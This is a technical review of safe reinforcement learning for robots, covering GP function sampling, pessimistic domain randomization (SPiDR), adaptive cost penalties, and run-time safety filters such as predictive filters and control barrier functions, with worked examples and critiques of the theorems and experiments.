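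The restriction to a bounded region matters because, on an unbounded domain, a draw from a squared-exponential GP becomes arbitrarily large somewhere, so the small-ball probability is zero and no number of draws is enough. Vignola and colleagues pass the state and action through a function with bounded output before applying the kernel. They do this to meet other conditions of their theorem, but it also solves this problem.

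### Reachable sets from sampled functions

Each sample is a complete model, so engineers can hold it fixed for a whole simulated run, which avoids most of the excess width of a tube.

The robot with the constant but unknown sideways drift never strays more than 1 cm from its path, but its tube grows to 5 cm. If engineers draw 459 values of the drift uniformly from −1 to 1 cm per step, at least one is within 0.02 cm per step of the true value with 99 percent confidence. Every sampled run stays within 1 cm of the path, so the tube only has to cover the remaining error of up to 0.02 cm per step. Because the controller reduces each deviation to 80 percent of its size at each step, that tube never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 cm. A planner that uses the samples can therefore accept the gap with 3 cm of clearance, which the 5 cm tube was too wide for.

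Prajapat and colleagues do the same for GP functions. They apply one sequence of commands to every sampled function and put a ball around each predicted state. In the simplest case, where the unknown function adds directly to the state, the radius follows

R_{t+1} = g R_t + ζ + w_max, starting from R_0 = 0,

where g is the factor by which the true dynamics can stretch a deviation in one step and w_max is the largest possible noise. If one function is within ζ of f⋆, the real robot stays inside that function's balls at every step. The union of all the balls therefore contains the whole real run with probability at least 1 − δ. More samples shrink ζ but not w_max, and if g is above 1 the balls still grow exponentially.

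A computer can't store a function with infinitely many independent values, but a simulated run needs only the values at the inputs it visits. The program draws the function's value at the first input, adds it to the GP's data as an exact observation, and draws the value at the next input given that observation. It repeats this at each new input so that all the values belong to one function, which independent draws would not ensure.

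Prajapat and colleagues tested the sets on a simulated car making an evasive lane change over 51 steps of 60 milliseconds. The GP learned from 45 noise-free data points how heading and steering angle move and turn the car. They built sets at 99 percent confidence from 2 × 10², 2 × 10⁴ and 2 × 10⁷ samples. The sets narrowed as the number of samples grew, and with enough samples the car's set stayed inside the track. Beyond a certain number, further samples reduced ζ only slightly. An earlier tube method for GPs, which treats model errors at successive steps as independent, was already extremely conservative after 14 steps, and its ellipsoids soon became too large to compute.

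The comparison supports holding each model fixed, though the conditions were favourable. The noise bound was only 10⁻⁶, so the test involved almost no aleatoric uncertainty. The commands came from a plan optimised on the true dynamics, so the test measured the width of the sets but not whether a planner would have found the manoeuvre.

The same paper uses the sets to build a controller. At each step, the controller plans one sequence of commands that keeps every remaining sample within tightened constraints, applies the first command and measures the new state. It then predicts again from that state and discards any sample whose new predictions differ from its old ones by more than the leftover error allows. The sample close to the robot always passes this check. Discarding the samples that fail makes the controller less cautious and ensures that the old plan, shifted by one step, still satisfies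 the constraints. If the first plan is feasible, the controller therefore keeps the real system within its constraints at every later step, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee requires bounded noise and a final region in which a known command keeps every sampled model.

For a simulated pendulum, 70 samples were enough for ζ = 0.002 and 99.9 percent confidence. The formula implies that each draw had about a 9 percent chance of landing close enough, with the GP fitted to 36 data points. The unknown function had only two inputs and one output, which makes this one of the easier cases. The controller brought the pendulum upright without exceeding its speed limit.

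Two details limit how far this result applies to a real machine. Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many draws fell near the mean, and the theorem does not account for error in that estimate. The controller was also about seven times too slow to run in real time, because one planning update took about 105 milliseconds and the simulated pendulum moved in steps of 15 milliseconds.

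### Training a policy on every sample

A controller that plans afresh at every step needs all its samples while the robot is moving. Vignola and colleagues use them only during training, in an algorithm called Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, or SBSRL, which works as follows:

1. Before the first run, draw N functions from the GP prior. Its mean can come from a simulator.
2. After each run on the robot, update the GP and clip every function to the confidence band. Where a function rises above the band, its value becomes the band's upper edge, and likewise below.
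3. Among the policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ_ζ on every function, choose the one with the highest reward under the GP's mean. Its predicted run must also pass through states with at least a set total of model uncertainty.
4. Run this policy on the robot and repeat. When no safe policy meets the uncertainty requirement, drop the requirement and keep the best safe policy.

Clipping uses the new data and keeps the close sample close to f⋆. If the band contains f⋆, moving a value from outside the band to its nearest edge brings it nearer to f⋆. Clipping once to the initial band is enough for safety, and repeated clipping is needed only to prove near-optimal reward.

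The uncertainty requirement replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. The requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest reward already visits enough uncertain states. On a pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five runs.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during learning and the final policy all have an expected cost of at most d on the real robot. One δ covers the chance that the confidence band is wrong, and the other covers the chance that no sampled model is close to the real robot. The theorem bounds the average cost over many runs, so a single run may exceed d. It assumes that some known policy keeps its cost below d by more than Δ_ζ for every function in the initial band. Checking this requires the kind of worst-case calculation that sampling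 was meant to replace, but the engineers need to do it for only one policy, which can be as conservative as standing still.

A second theorem shows that learning stops after finitely many runs and yields a near-optimal policy. The policy is near-optimal among those that SBSRL can reach from the initial safe policies along a continuous path of safe policies.

### How large the margin has to be

The margin in step 3 is

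Δ_ζ = ζ √q T² c_max / σ_w,

where T is the number of steps, c_max the largest cost of one step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. If each coordinate of the sampled function is within ζ of the robot's, the two predictions of the next state differ by at most ζ√q. Both predictions have the same Gaussian noise around them, so they overlap heavily when this distance is small compared with σ_w. The expected future cost lies between 0 and T c_max, and one step on the wrong model changes it by at most T c_max · ζ√q/σ_w. Over T steps, this adds up to Δ_ζ.

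For a state with four coordinates in metres, a run of 100 steps, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.01 m, the margin is 2,000,000 ζ. The total cost of a run can reach 100, and keeping the margin to 1 requires ζ to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ m. One sampled function must therefore match the robot to within half a micrometre at every state and action, even though the noise in a single step is about a centimetre.

No computer could draw enough samples for that. A function that is close everywhere must also be close at any one input, so the number of draws needed at one input is a lower bound for any kernel. Suppose the GP's standard deviation at some input is 1 cm and its mean there is exactly right. A draw falls within half a micrometre of the mean with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵ in one coordinate and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in all four. Getting at least one close sample with 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ draws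 at this input alone.

Much of this number comes from the division by σ_w, which makes the margin larger for a robot with less noise, even though such a robot is easier to predict. The Wasserstein argument behind the SPiDR bound avoids the division. If the expected future cost changes by at most L per metre, a margin of T L ζ√q is enough. With L = 10, the tolerance becomes half a millimetre, and the minimum number of draws at one input falls to about 1.8 million. But L can grow exponentially with the length of the run unless the policy shrinks deviations, and Vignola and colleagues chose Gaussian noise partly to avoid that growth. The Wasserstein version would probably be better for a policy that steers the robot back towards its path.

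### Tests with 30 functions and with five networks

In their GP experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples and chose the margin by experiment. They tested two tasks: swinging up a pendulum with a budget on its angular speed, and swinging up a pole on a cart with a budget on the cart's distance from the centre. Over five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every learning run on both tasks and earned nearly the best possible reward. A baseline that applied the constraint only to the GP's mean exceeded the budget on both tasks.

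This comparison isolates the effect of using several models. It is a weaker test of the theorem, because the main experiments drew each step's transition independently from the GP's prediction, which does not produce one consistent function. The planner also treated the constraints as penalties, so a high enough reward could outweigh a violation.

A separate comparison tested sampling complete functions. Drawing functions once from the prior and then clipping them, the method closest to the theory, produced no violations on either task. Drawing new functions from the updated GP before each run produced small violations on the cart task, with an average of 0.0057 and a standard deviation of 0.0127 across the five seeds. Those figures would result if four seeds had no violation and the fifth exceeded the limit by about 0.03. Independent draws at each step also produced no violations, so these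 tests provide no evidence that the method closest to the theory was safer in practice. Both tasks are small and smooth, and may be too easy to reveal a difference.

Vignola and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks for a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to drive around tyres to a goal, with 60 commands per second and delays in both the motors and the cameras that tracked it. Because of these delays, each network received a short history of states and commands, 45 numbers in total. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres.

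A safe but suboptimal policy first drove the car for about seven minutes, collecting 25,000 real transitions. SBSRL trained on these before taking over, then learned for 75 runs with each of three random seeds. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget, whereas a version that used only the average of the five cost predictions incurred higher costs.

Simulated tests covered five more tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout learning in all of them. MBPO, a standard algorithm that learns from an ensemble without any safety margin, exceeded it in some. On the cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward.

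The seeds are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if 45 percent of all training attempts broke the constraint at some point, five independent attempts would all succeed about 5 percent of the time. With three attempts, the same would be true at a failure rate of 63 percent. The 25 simulated runs per task are stronger evidence, but they started from only five pretrained models, so they were not fully independent.

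### What fewer samples still guarantee

With 30 samples, 99 percent confidence is possible only at a much larger tolerance. In the example with four coordinates and a standard deviation of 1 cm, the tolerance would be about 9 mm, even for closeness at a single input. The theorem would then require a margin of about 17,000, although the total cost of a run can't exceed 100. Keeping the margin at 1 would reduce the confidence almost to zero. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the policies in these experiments, and Vignola and colleagues describe their sample count as a conservative worst-case bound.

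The good results have a simpler explanation. A sample protects the robot whenever the policy does at least as badly on the constraint with that sample as on the robot, however different the two models are. In braking, any sampled floor that is more slippery than the real one is enough. If the real μ is 0.5, 30 uniform draws almost certainly include such a floor. If it is 0.32, the probability is 79 percent, and if it is 0.3, no draw can be more slippery. With the 2.3 cm margin, a sample within 0.01 of μ = 0.3 also protects the robot in that last case, and the probability of drawing one is 53 percent. A few samples therefore protect a typical robot well but an extreme one poorly, and engineers usually can't tell which kind they have.

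A scenario guarantee is still possible. If the finished policy satisfies the constraint on 30 new functions drawn from the GP, then with 99 percent confidence it violates the constraint on at most 14 percent of the GP's functions. However, the real robot may not be typical of those functions.

An ensemble of neural networks loses more of the guarantee than a small GP sample does. For a GP, the small-ball argument gives every draw a known minimum chance of landing near f⋆, so more draws always make it likelier that one is close. Networks can share the same error, so they have no such minimum, and a hundred of them could be as wrong as five. Vignola and colleagues say that the ensemble version "does not inherit the GP theorems", so the case for using it on the race car rests on the results of the runs.

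## Penalising uncertainty during training in randomised simulators

Most robotics teams use domain randomization rather than drawing functions from a Gaussian process or searching for a worst-case model. As and colleagues call domain randomization the de facto tool for sim-to-real transfer. *ZEST* (2026), which teaches robots athletic skills, uses a typical training recipe of sensor noise, random pushes, varied friction and slightly varied masses. It keeps the variation modest because too much makes policies overly cautious or aggressive.

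There is a good case for keeping randomised simulators and building safety into the training, since they already handle contacts and camera images, and thousands of copies run in parallel. SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") does this by adding one term to the cost, without changing the training algorithm. Lemma 4.1 gives a theoretical reason to expect this term to help. The real cost can exceed the simulated cost only to the extent that the policy visits states where the simulators are wrong, so a policy that avoids those states should transfer safely.

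### What theory says about plain randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask how much reward a policy loses when it moves from randomised simulators to the robot. In their simplest setting there are M equally likely simulators, and one of them matches the robot exactly. The policy has a memory, so it can work out from past states and actions which simulator it is in. They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most K steps on average. Over a run of T steps, the policy with the best average reward then falls short of the best policy for the real robot by at most a constant times

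K √(M³ T ln(MT)).

The proof starts from a different policy that learns about its surroundings as it acts and has a loss of at most B in every simulator. The policy with the best average reward must therefore also have an average loss of at most B. Losses are never negative, because no policy can beat the optimum in any simulator, so the loss in any one of the M simulators is at most MB. This bound applies to the robot because one of the simulators matches it exactly.

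The bound grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long runs, but it is uninformative for short runs. With M = 10, K = 10, rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1, the bound improves on the trivial limit only after about 1.7 million steps, or about nine hours at 50 commands per second.

None of this guarantees that the policy will respect a constraint. The learning policy in the proof may make mistakes while it identifies its simulator, because a little reward lost early hardly matters over a long run, but an early collision matters however long the run is. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage such as a broken leg. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to T.

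Averaging also gives a much less useful result for cost. If M costs average at most d, one of them can be as high as Md, as with the braking robot, whose cost on a slippery floor was ten times its average budget. The later theory listed in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses other questions, such as sample efficiency in linear systems.

### How SPiDR works

SPiDR changes only the way training runs are recorded:

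1. Draw N simulators from the designer's distribution. For each one, draw an ensemble of n further simulators.
2. Run the current policy in each of the N simulators. At every step, the simulator returns a reward, a cost and the next state.
3. From the same state and action, simulate one step in each of the n ensemble members. Compute the variance of their results for each state coordinate, and add these variances up to get v(s, a).
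4. Record the cost as c(s, a) + λ v(s, a), where λ is a weight that the engineers choose. Discard the ensemble's predictions and continue from the state that the main simulator returned.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any algorithm for CMDPs, keeping the average penalised cost within the budget d.

Suppose the braking robot can choose how hard to brake as well as where. If it brakes at full force from 2 m/s, its speed after 0.1 seconds is 1.71 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.3 and 1.31 m/s on one with μ = 0.7. The simulators' predictions differ, so the robot receives a penalty. If it commands a deceleration of only 2.9 m/s², every floor in the range has enough grip to provide it. All the simulators then predict 1.71 m/s, and the penalty is zero. This gentler stop takes 0.69 m. With a large enough λ, the robot therefore learns to brake early and gently without being told which floor is the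 most slippery.

As and colleagues plotted v for a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They found that v was highest for strong actions and when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push decides which way it falls. The penalty makes the policy cautious mainly in states like these, whereas a stricter budget would treat all states alike.

One weakness of v is that it adds variances in different units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their contribution by 10,000. The single weight λ cannot correct the balance between positions and speeds, so the engineers have to do that by scaling the state sensibly.

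### The proven penalty and the one in the code

Theorem 4.2 of the SPiDR paper guarantees that the trained policy meets its budget on the real robot, but for a different penalty:

(γL / (1 − γ)) · max_ξ W_ξ(s, a).

Here W_ξ is again the Wasserstein distance between the predictions of simulator ξ and the real dynamics, and L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. By Lemma 4.1, the average penalised cost is at least the real cost. Any policy that keeps the penalised cost within d is therefore safe, though such a policy may not exist.

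This penalty is larger than it needs to be. A penalty of γL · W_ξ(s, a) at each step would be enough, because adding it up over the run already supplies the factor 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the theorem's version is 100 times as large. The guarantee still holds, but fewer policies can satisfy the penalised constraint.

Nobody can compute either version without knowing the real dynamics, so the algorithm uses λv instead. An appendix connects the two. Under three conditions, with probability at least 1 − α,

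max_ξ W_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The first condition limits the mismatch. The next-state distributions of the real robot and of every simulator must lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from a mixture of all the simulators' predictions. The divergence is infinite if the robot can do something that no simulator does. It is also infinite for the braking simulators, because each predicts one exact speed while the mixture covers a continuous range. The condition therefore requires simulators with noise.

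The second condition is that the state space has a limited diameter. The third is that, for every state and action, the simulated next states lie on average at least c₃ from their mean. As and colleagues explain that the variance underestimates any mismatch if all the predictions coincide. They consider the condition mild because real systems have process and sensor noise. But uniform noise raises v by the same amount everywhere, so it helps satisfy the condition but doesn't help identify where the simulators are wrong.

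The code keeps only the first term of the bound, and the others can be large. The proof gives C₂ = (4/3)D + 2c₃, where D is the diameter of the space. If D is 10 m and ε = 0.01, the second term is at least 0.13 m per step, which could add 13 to the total cost for γ = 0.99 and L = 1. With an ensemble of eight and 99 percent confidence, the third term is more than 2D, although a Wasserstein distance cannot exceed D. The constants also grow with the number of states, so strictly the theorem covers only systems with finitely many states.

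A large enough λ would cover these terms too, because the third condition keeps v at or above c₃² everywhere. But if all we know about W_ξ is that it can't exceed the diameter, λ would have to be so large that the penalty at every step was at least γL times the diameter, and probably no useful policy could stay within its budget. The theory gives a reason to expect disagreement and danger to occur together, but it doesn't provide a value of λ that makes a particular robot safe.

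In practice, the engineers first measure the typical size of v in simulation and choose λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of an unsafe step. They then test the policy on the real robot and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment uses no real data, so the engineers must rely on prior knowledge to choose a λ large enough to make it safe. The final policy depends on real data, and the tuning deliberately leaves it little margin below the budget.

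### Results on two robots and in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained with five random seeds and ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. On both robots, policies trained with plain randomization far exceeded the budget they had met in simulation.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. SPiDR stayed within its budget on the real car. It also earned more reward than plain randomisation, because its slower policies did not overshoot the goal. Training with a stricter budget, a simpler remedy, reduced the costs on the real car but still broke the constraint. Even a training budget of zero was not enough, partly because the algorithm never found a policy that met it.

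The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and turning. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which any joint went beyond 75 percent of its limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. On the robot, SPiDR satisfied this constraint with two reinforcement learning algorithms, while plain randomization violated it with both. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward on the real robot, so the penalty had little effect on reward there.

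The Go1 tests also included RAMU, a robust method by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman. It trains in a single simulator and allows for model error by making its estimates of future reward and cost pessimistic. RAMU completed 12 ± 4.8 percent of its trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed all of its own. This difference is probably due more to randomisation than to the penalty. As and colleagues say the likely reason for RAMU's falls is that it used its default settings and no randomised simulators. They did not test a combination of the two methods. On simulated benchmark tasks where randomisation mattered less, RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR.

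Plain randomization, which is SPiDR with λ = 0, is therefore the better baseline. The large difference on both robots is good evidence that the penalty reduces violations, but weaker evidence that a given SPiDR policy is safe, because five or ten trials are few and the team used the same robots to choose λ.

In each of six simulated tasks, the test simulator differed from the training simulators in ways that randomization had not covered, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. In all six, SPiDR again met the budget and plain randomization exceeded it.

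On three of these tasks, the team varied the ensemble size from 1 to 128. Disagreement cannot be measured with only one member. With eight or more members, the policy stayed within the budget on every task, and training time rose only slightly up to 32 members. In a separate test with camera images, training took 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without.

### Choosing the weight

The results depend heavily on λ. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, SPiDR stayed safe on three simulated tasks but earned less reward than their own method, which tests each policy on real data before deploying it. To get these results from SPiDR, they had to tune λ separately for each task, using the environment that stood in for the real robot. For a simulated running robot, the rule of thumb gave λ = 7, and tuning reduced it to 0.1. For a robot crossing an icy lake, the rule gave λ = 120, but no policy could meet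 the penalised budget at that value, so they used 5.

Wider randomisation makes the choice harder because it increases v everywhere. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises the SPiDR experiments for randomising very little, and warns that the penalty can become too conservative when the range of simulators is large. One way around this is to start with a cautious policy and keep learning in the target environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this with initial policies trained using SPiDR. In its simulated tests, the learner came close to the best possible reward without breaking the constraint during learning.

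The weight can also adjust itself. Conservative and Adaptive Penalty, or CAP, is Ma and colleagues' method for dynamics models learned from real data. It adds a penalty κu(s, a) to the cost and updates κ after every real run:

κ ← max(0, κ + η (measured cost − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. A run over budget makes the next policy more cautious, and a run under budget makes it less so.

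For small problems with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues also prove that a fixed penalty is safe. It is proportional to

u(s, a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8 n(s, a)) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s, a) counts how often the data contain that pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the penalised budget also meets the real one. Unlike ensemble variance, this penalty depends on how much real data there is, so models that share an error cannot make it vanish.

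The proven penalty is too strict to use. In a grid of 64 states with four actions and δ = 0.01, u falls below 1 only after 93 visits to a state-action pair. Visiting every pair that often would take almost 24,000 samples, more than the 15,000 that the grid-world experiment collected in total. The algorithm therefore uses an unproven penalty, κ/√n(s, a). With the adaptive κ, the algorithm broke no constraint in any of the 100 grid worlds, whereas every fixed κ produced some unsafe policies.

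Larger tasks were harder. With a speed limit on a simulated running robot, CAP exceeded the limit in fewer than two of 100 training runs. On a simulated race track seen from above, where the car was never supposed to skid, it broke the constraint in about 93 of 200 runs, which was still fewer than the algorithms that learned without a model. With a limit of zero, the measured cost can never fall below the limit, so κ can only rise, and it rises only after the car has skidded. SPiDR starts high and moves down, which is better suited to a robot that must be safe on its first run.

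CAP's penalty for the running robot is the largest spread that any single network predicts for the next state, not the disagreement between networks. This spread mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. CAP still did well on this robot, which suggests that the feedback on κ mattered more than the exact form of the penalty.

### When the simulators share an error

A penalty on disagreement has no effect where all the simulators make the same mistake. Suppose the error of simulator j is e_j = c + u_j, where c is common to all the simulators and u_j is specific to simulator j. The difference between simulators i and j is then u_i − u_j, because c cancels. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026) points out that when simulators are used to estimate physical quantities, a shared error shifts the average of the family, and the spread doesn't reveal the shift.

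*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the size of the effect for groups of AI judges, and the algebra applies equally to simulators. If J errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If eight simulators each have a typical error of 10 cm and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, their predictions differ from the average by only about 1 cm. The paper concludes that disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share without an external reference or further assumptions.

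The penalty can even steer a policy towards such an error. The gentle policy starts braking 0.69 m from the wall and receives no penalty, because its outcome is the same in all the simulators. Suppose the real brakes have the 0.1-second delay described earlier, which no simulator includes. If the policy keeps to its planned deceleration, it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s on every floor in the range. A policy that brakes at full force from the same distance is penalised because its outcomes differ between simulators, yet it would still stop in time on most of these floors.

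In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three neural networks to predict what a camera would see next as a simulated disc pushed a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery halfway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal value. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal value. The networks' predictions depended little on how the block had moved between frames, so the networks could not detect the change in the floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble of networks would help.

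They tested only three networks, trained much more briefly than the published model, on a single task. The result also applies more directly to learned ensembles like CAP's than to SPiDR. Their networks differed only in their random starting weights and training samples, whereas SPiDR's simulators differ in physical parameters chosen by an engineer. If friction is among those parameters, the simulators' predictions will differ on a slippery floor, but the objection still applies to anything the engineer left out.

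SPiDR has stayed safe despite some omissions of this kind. In the simulated race-car task, the test simulator included tyre forces that every training simulator lacked, and SPiDR was the only method tested that met the budget. Tangri and Calliess found that SPiDR also stayed safe in a task where every training simulator lacked a one-step delay, although they had tuned λ in the environment with the delay. In the race-car task, the training simulators probably differed in something else, such as the effect of the throttle, so the penalty favoured slower driving, which relies less on tyre grip. This protection works when caution about the known uncertainty also reduces the effect of the unknown one, but in the braking example caution increases that effect.

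Increasing λ doesn't help where v is zero. Engineers have to find the missing effect and model it, which usually takes data from the robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 case in which randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. The team first had to improve its model of the motors, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. Khan and Šiljak found that the difference between the predicted and actual next observations did respond to the slippery floor, roughly doubling. This signal is available only after the robot has taken the step, so it can't warn a policy during training, but it can trigger a correction while the robot is running.

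## Checking and correcting actions at run time

Engineers can also leave the trained policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces any that might lead to a constraint violation.

Filters remove the need to certify the policy. Engineers need only a simple backup controller, such as full braking, and a test of whether the backup could still keep the robot safe after the policy's next action. If it could, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup takes over. A robot that starts in a state from which the backup works therefore stays in such states, whatever the policy proposes. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, point out that the backup can be simpler than the policy because it doesn't have to perform the task well.

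Suppose the braking robot receives 50 commands a second, so at 2 m/s it moves 4 cm between commands. Its stopping distance at μ = 0.3 is 0.68 m. The filter lets the policy keep driving as long as the robot will still be at least that far from the wall at the next command. The robot therefore starts braking between 0.68 and 0.72 m from the wall, even if its policy is a network that never brakes.

The 0.68 m comes from a model, so the filter can fail if the model is wrong. For example, with the unmodelled 0.1-second brake delay from earlier, the robot still hits the wall on the more slippery floors. But unlike a prediction of the whole run, a filter uses a new measurement of the state at every step, so model errors can build up only over the length of the backup, about 0.7 seconds here.

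### Searching for a backup plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compute a new backup at every step. Their predictive safety filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions that begins as close as possible to the proposal and keeps every predicted state within the constraints. The sequence must end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
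3. The robot takes the first action of this sequence, which is the proposal itself if the proposal was safe.
4. If the next search fails, the filter searches for a plan that is one step shorter. With a perfect model this always succeeds, because the rest of the previous plan is still available.

With an imperfect model, the robot doesn't arrive exactly where the plan predicted, and the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints more for later steps. If every limit is scaled to 1, the i-th planned state has to stay below 1 − τ_i, where

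τ_i = τ (1 − ρ^{i/2}) / (1 − √ρ).

The margin τ allows for one step of model error, and ρ, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback could remove a deviation. In a simulated pendulum task with τ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the last step of the 20-step plan could use only 62 percent of each limit, and a plan of 58 steps would have had no room left.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every τ, the filter works if the model error is small enough. If the first search also succeeds, the robot stays safe at all times with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't give the size of that error, and they suggest finding it by simulation, so in practice the margin depends partly on samples. The filter also rejects plans through regions where the model is too uncertain. The pendulum learned to swing up in eight runs without breaking its angle limits, whereas the same learning policy broke them without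 the filter.

Bastani and colleagues' method, statistical model predictive shielding, checks the backup by sampling. It simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to 100 steps of the backup, with random disturbances. The backup has to bring the robot near a resting state (being parked, for a car), where a simple feedback controller can hold it. The robot takes the policy's action only if every simulation succeeds. By the zero-failure formula, 59 successful simulations are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the violation probability is at most 5 percent.

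Those figures apply to a single step. To cover a run of 200 steps at the same levels, a union bound requires about 33,000 simulations per step. The paper's main theorem covers runs of any length by making the check stricter over time, but would require about 18.5 million simulations at step 200. The experiments used 59 simulations per step throughout. The filtered policies were safe in all 100 runs of each test, but a simulated bicycle switched to the backup and made no further progress in about half of its runs.

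For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the method took 3.03 seconds to make one decision at the 1 percent level, compared with an estimated 1,958 seconds for an earlier method. Even at the 5 percent level, a decision took 0.39 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that needs a command every 0.02 seconds.

When the dynamics are unknown, an ensemble of neural networks can serve as the model. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, planned with five networks. Each network predicts a tube around the planned path, and the filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the constraints. The safety argument assumes that the tubes contain the real robot's path, which may be false if the networks share an error. In four simulated tasks, the filter usually failed to find a plan in at most 2 percent of steps,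 but in the worst case, on a two-link arm, it failed in about 39 percent. Adding a rough physical model with parameters 20 percent off reduced constraint violations by about a factor of ten.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, or CBF, replaces the search with one inequality. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero on the boundary. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the version for a robot that follows a commanded velocity v exactly. It requires

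∇h · v ≥ −α h,

where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. The permitted speed of approach falls with h, so the robot never crosses the boundary. If the policy's velocity breaks the condition, the smallest correction that restores it is

v_safe = v + [(−α h − ∇h · v) / ‖∇h‖²] ∇h.

Suppose h is the distance to a wall, the robot is 0.5 m away, and α is 2 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes moving at 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

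If the real velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to e, the robust form subtracts the worst effect of that error in advance:

∇h · v − ‖∇h‖ e ≥ −α h.

With e = 0.2 m/s, the robot may approach at no more than 0.8 m/s from the same distance. Without the error term, it could overshoot the boundary by up to e/α = 10 cm. The value of e has to come from a plausible set or from measurements, and the guarantee fails if e is too small.

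Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the error that arises because a simulator updates the velocity only once every Δt seconds. If this error lowers h by at most m per step, then after k steps

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h_0 − m/(αΔt).

The last term stays the same however long the run is, because the condition pushes the robot back when h is too low.

The inequality also assumes that the motors can carry out the correction. The braking robot can't change its speed instantly. To keep its speed at αh, it has to decelerate at αv, which is 4 m/s² when v is 2 m/s and α is 2 per second. A floor with μ = 0.3 allows only 2.9 m/s². Lowering α to 1.47 would respect this limit, but the robot would have to start slowing 1.36 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. A better barrier includes the speed:

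h = x − v²/(2 · 0.3 · g),

where x is the distance to the wall. This h is positive exactly when the robot can still stop on the most slippery floor. Such formulas are much harder to find for walking robots. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, call it exceptionally difficult to construct valid barrier functions for robots that repeatedly make and break contact with the ground.

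### Safe sets that change as data arrive

Reachability analysis computes the boundary from the dynamics, so the designer doesn't have to guess a formula. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the danger zone, with negative values inside it. The safety value of a state is

V(x) = max over control strategies of [ min over time of l(x_t) ],

which is the closest the robot will come to danger if it does everything it can to stay away. A safe strategy exists wherever V is positive or zero.

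Exact computation is intractable beyond about five state dimensions, according to Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*. They approximate V as follows:

1. Before deployment, use reinforcement learning to train a safety policy that takes the state and the uncertain physical parameters, such as a mass, as inputs.
2. At each step on the robot, simulate this policy under every parameter value that is still plausible, and record the smallest distance to danger.
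3. If that distance is above a threshold, allow any action. Otherwise use the safety policy.
4. Use the robot's observed movement to narrow the range of parameters.

If the plausible set is a finite list that contains the true parameter, the computed value is never higher than the true one, so the filter is conservative. Shih and colleagues' method loses this guarantee when the parameter is continuous, because the program checks only selected values. The threshold must also leave a margin for the effect of any single action, since the filter tests the current state, not the next one.

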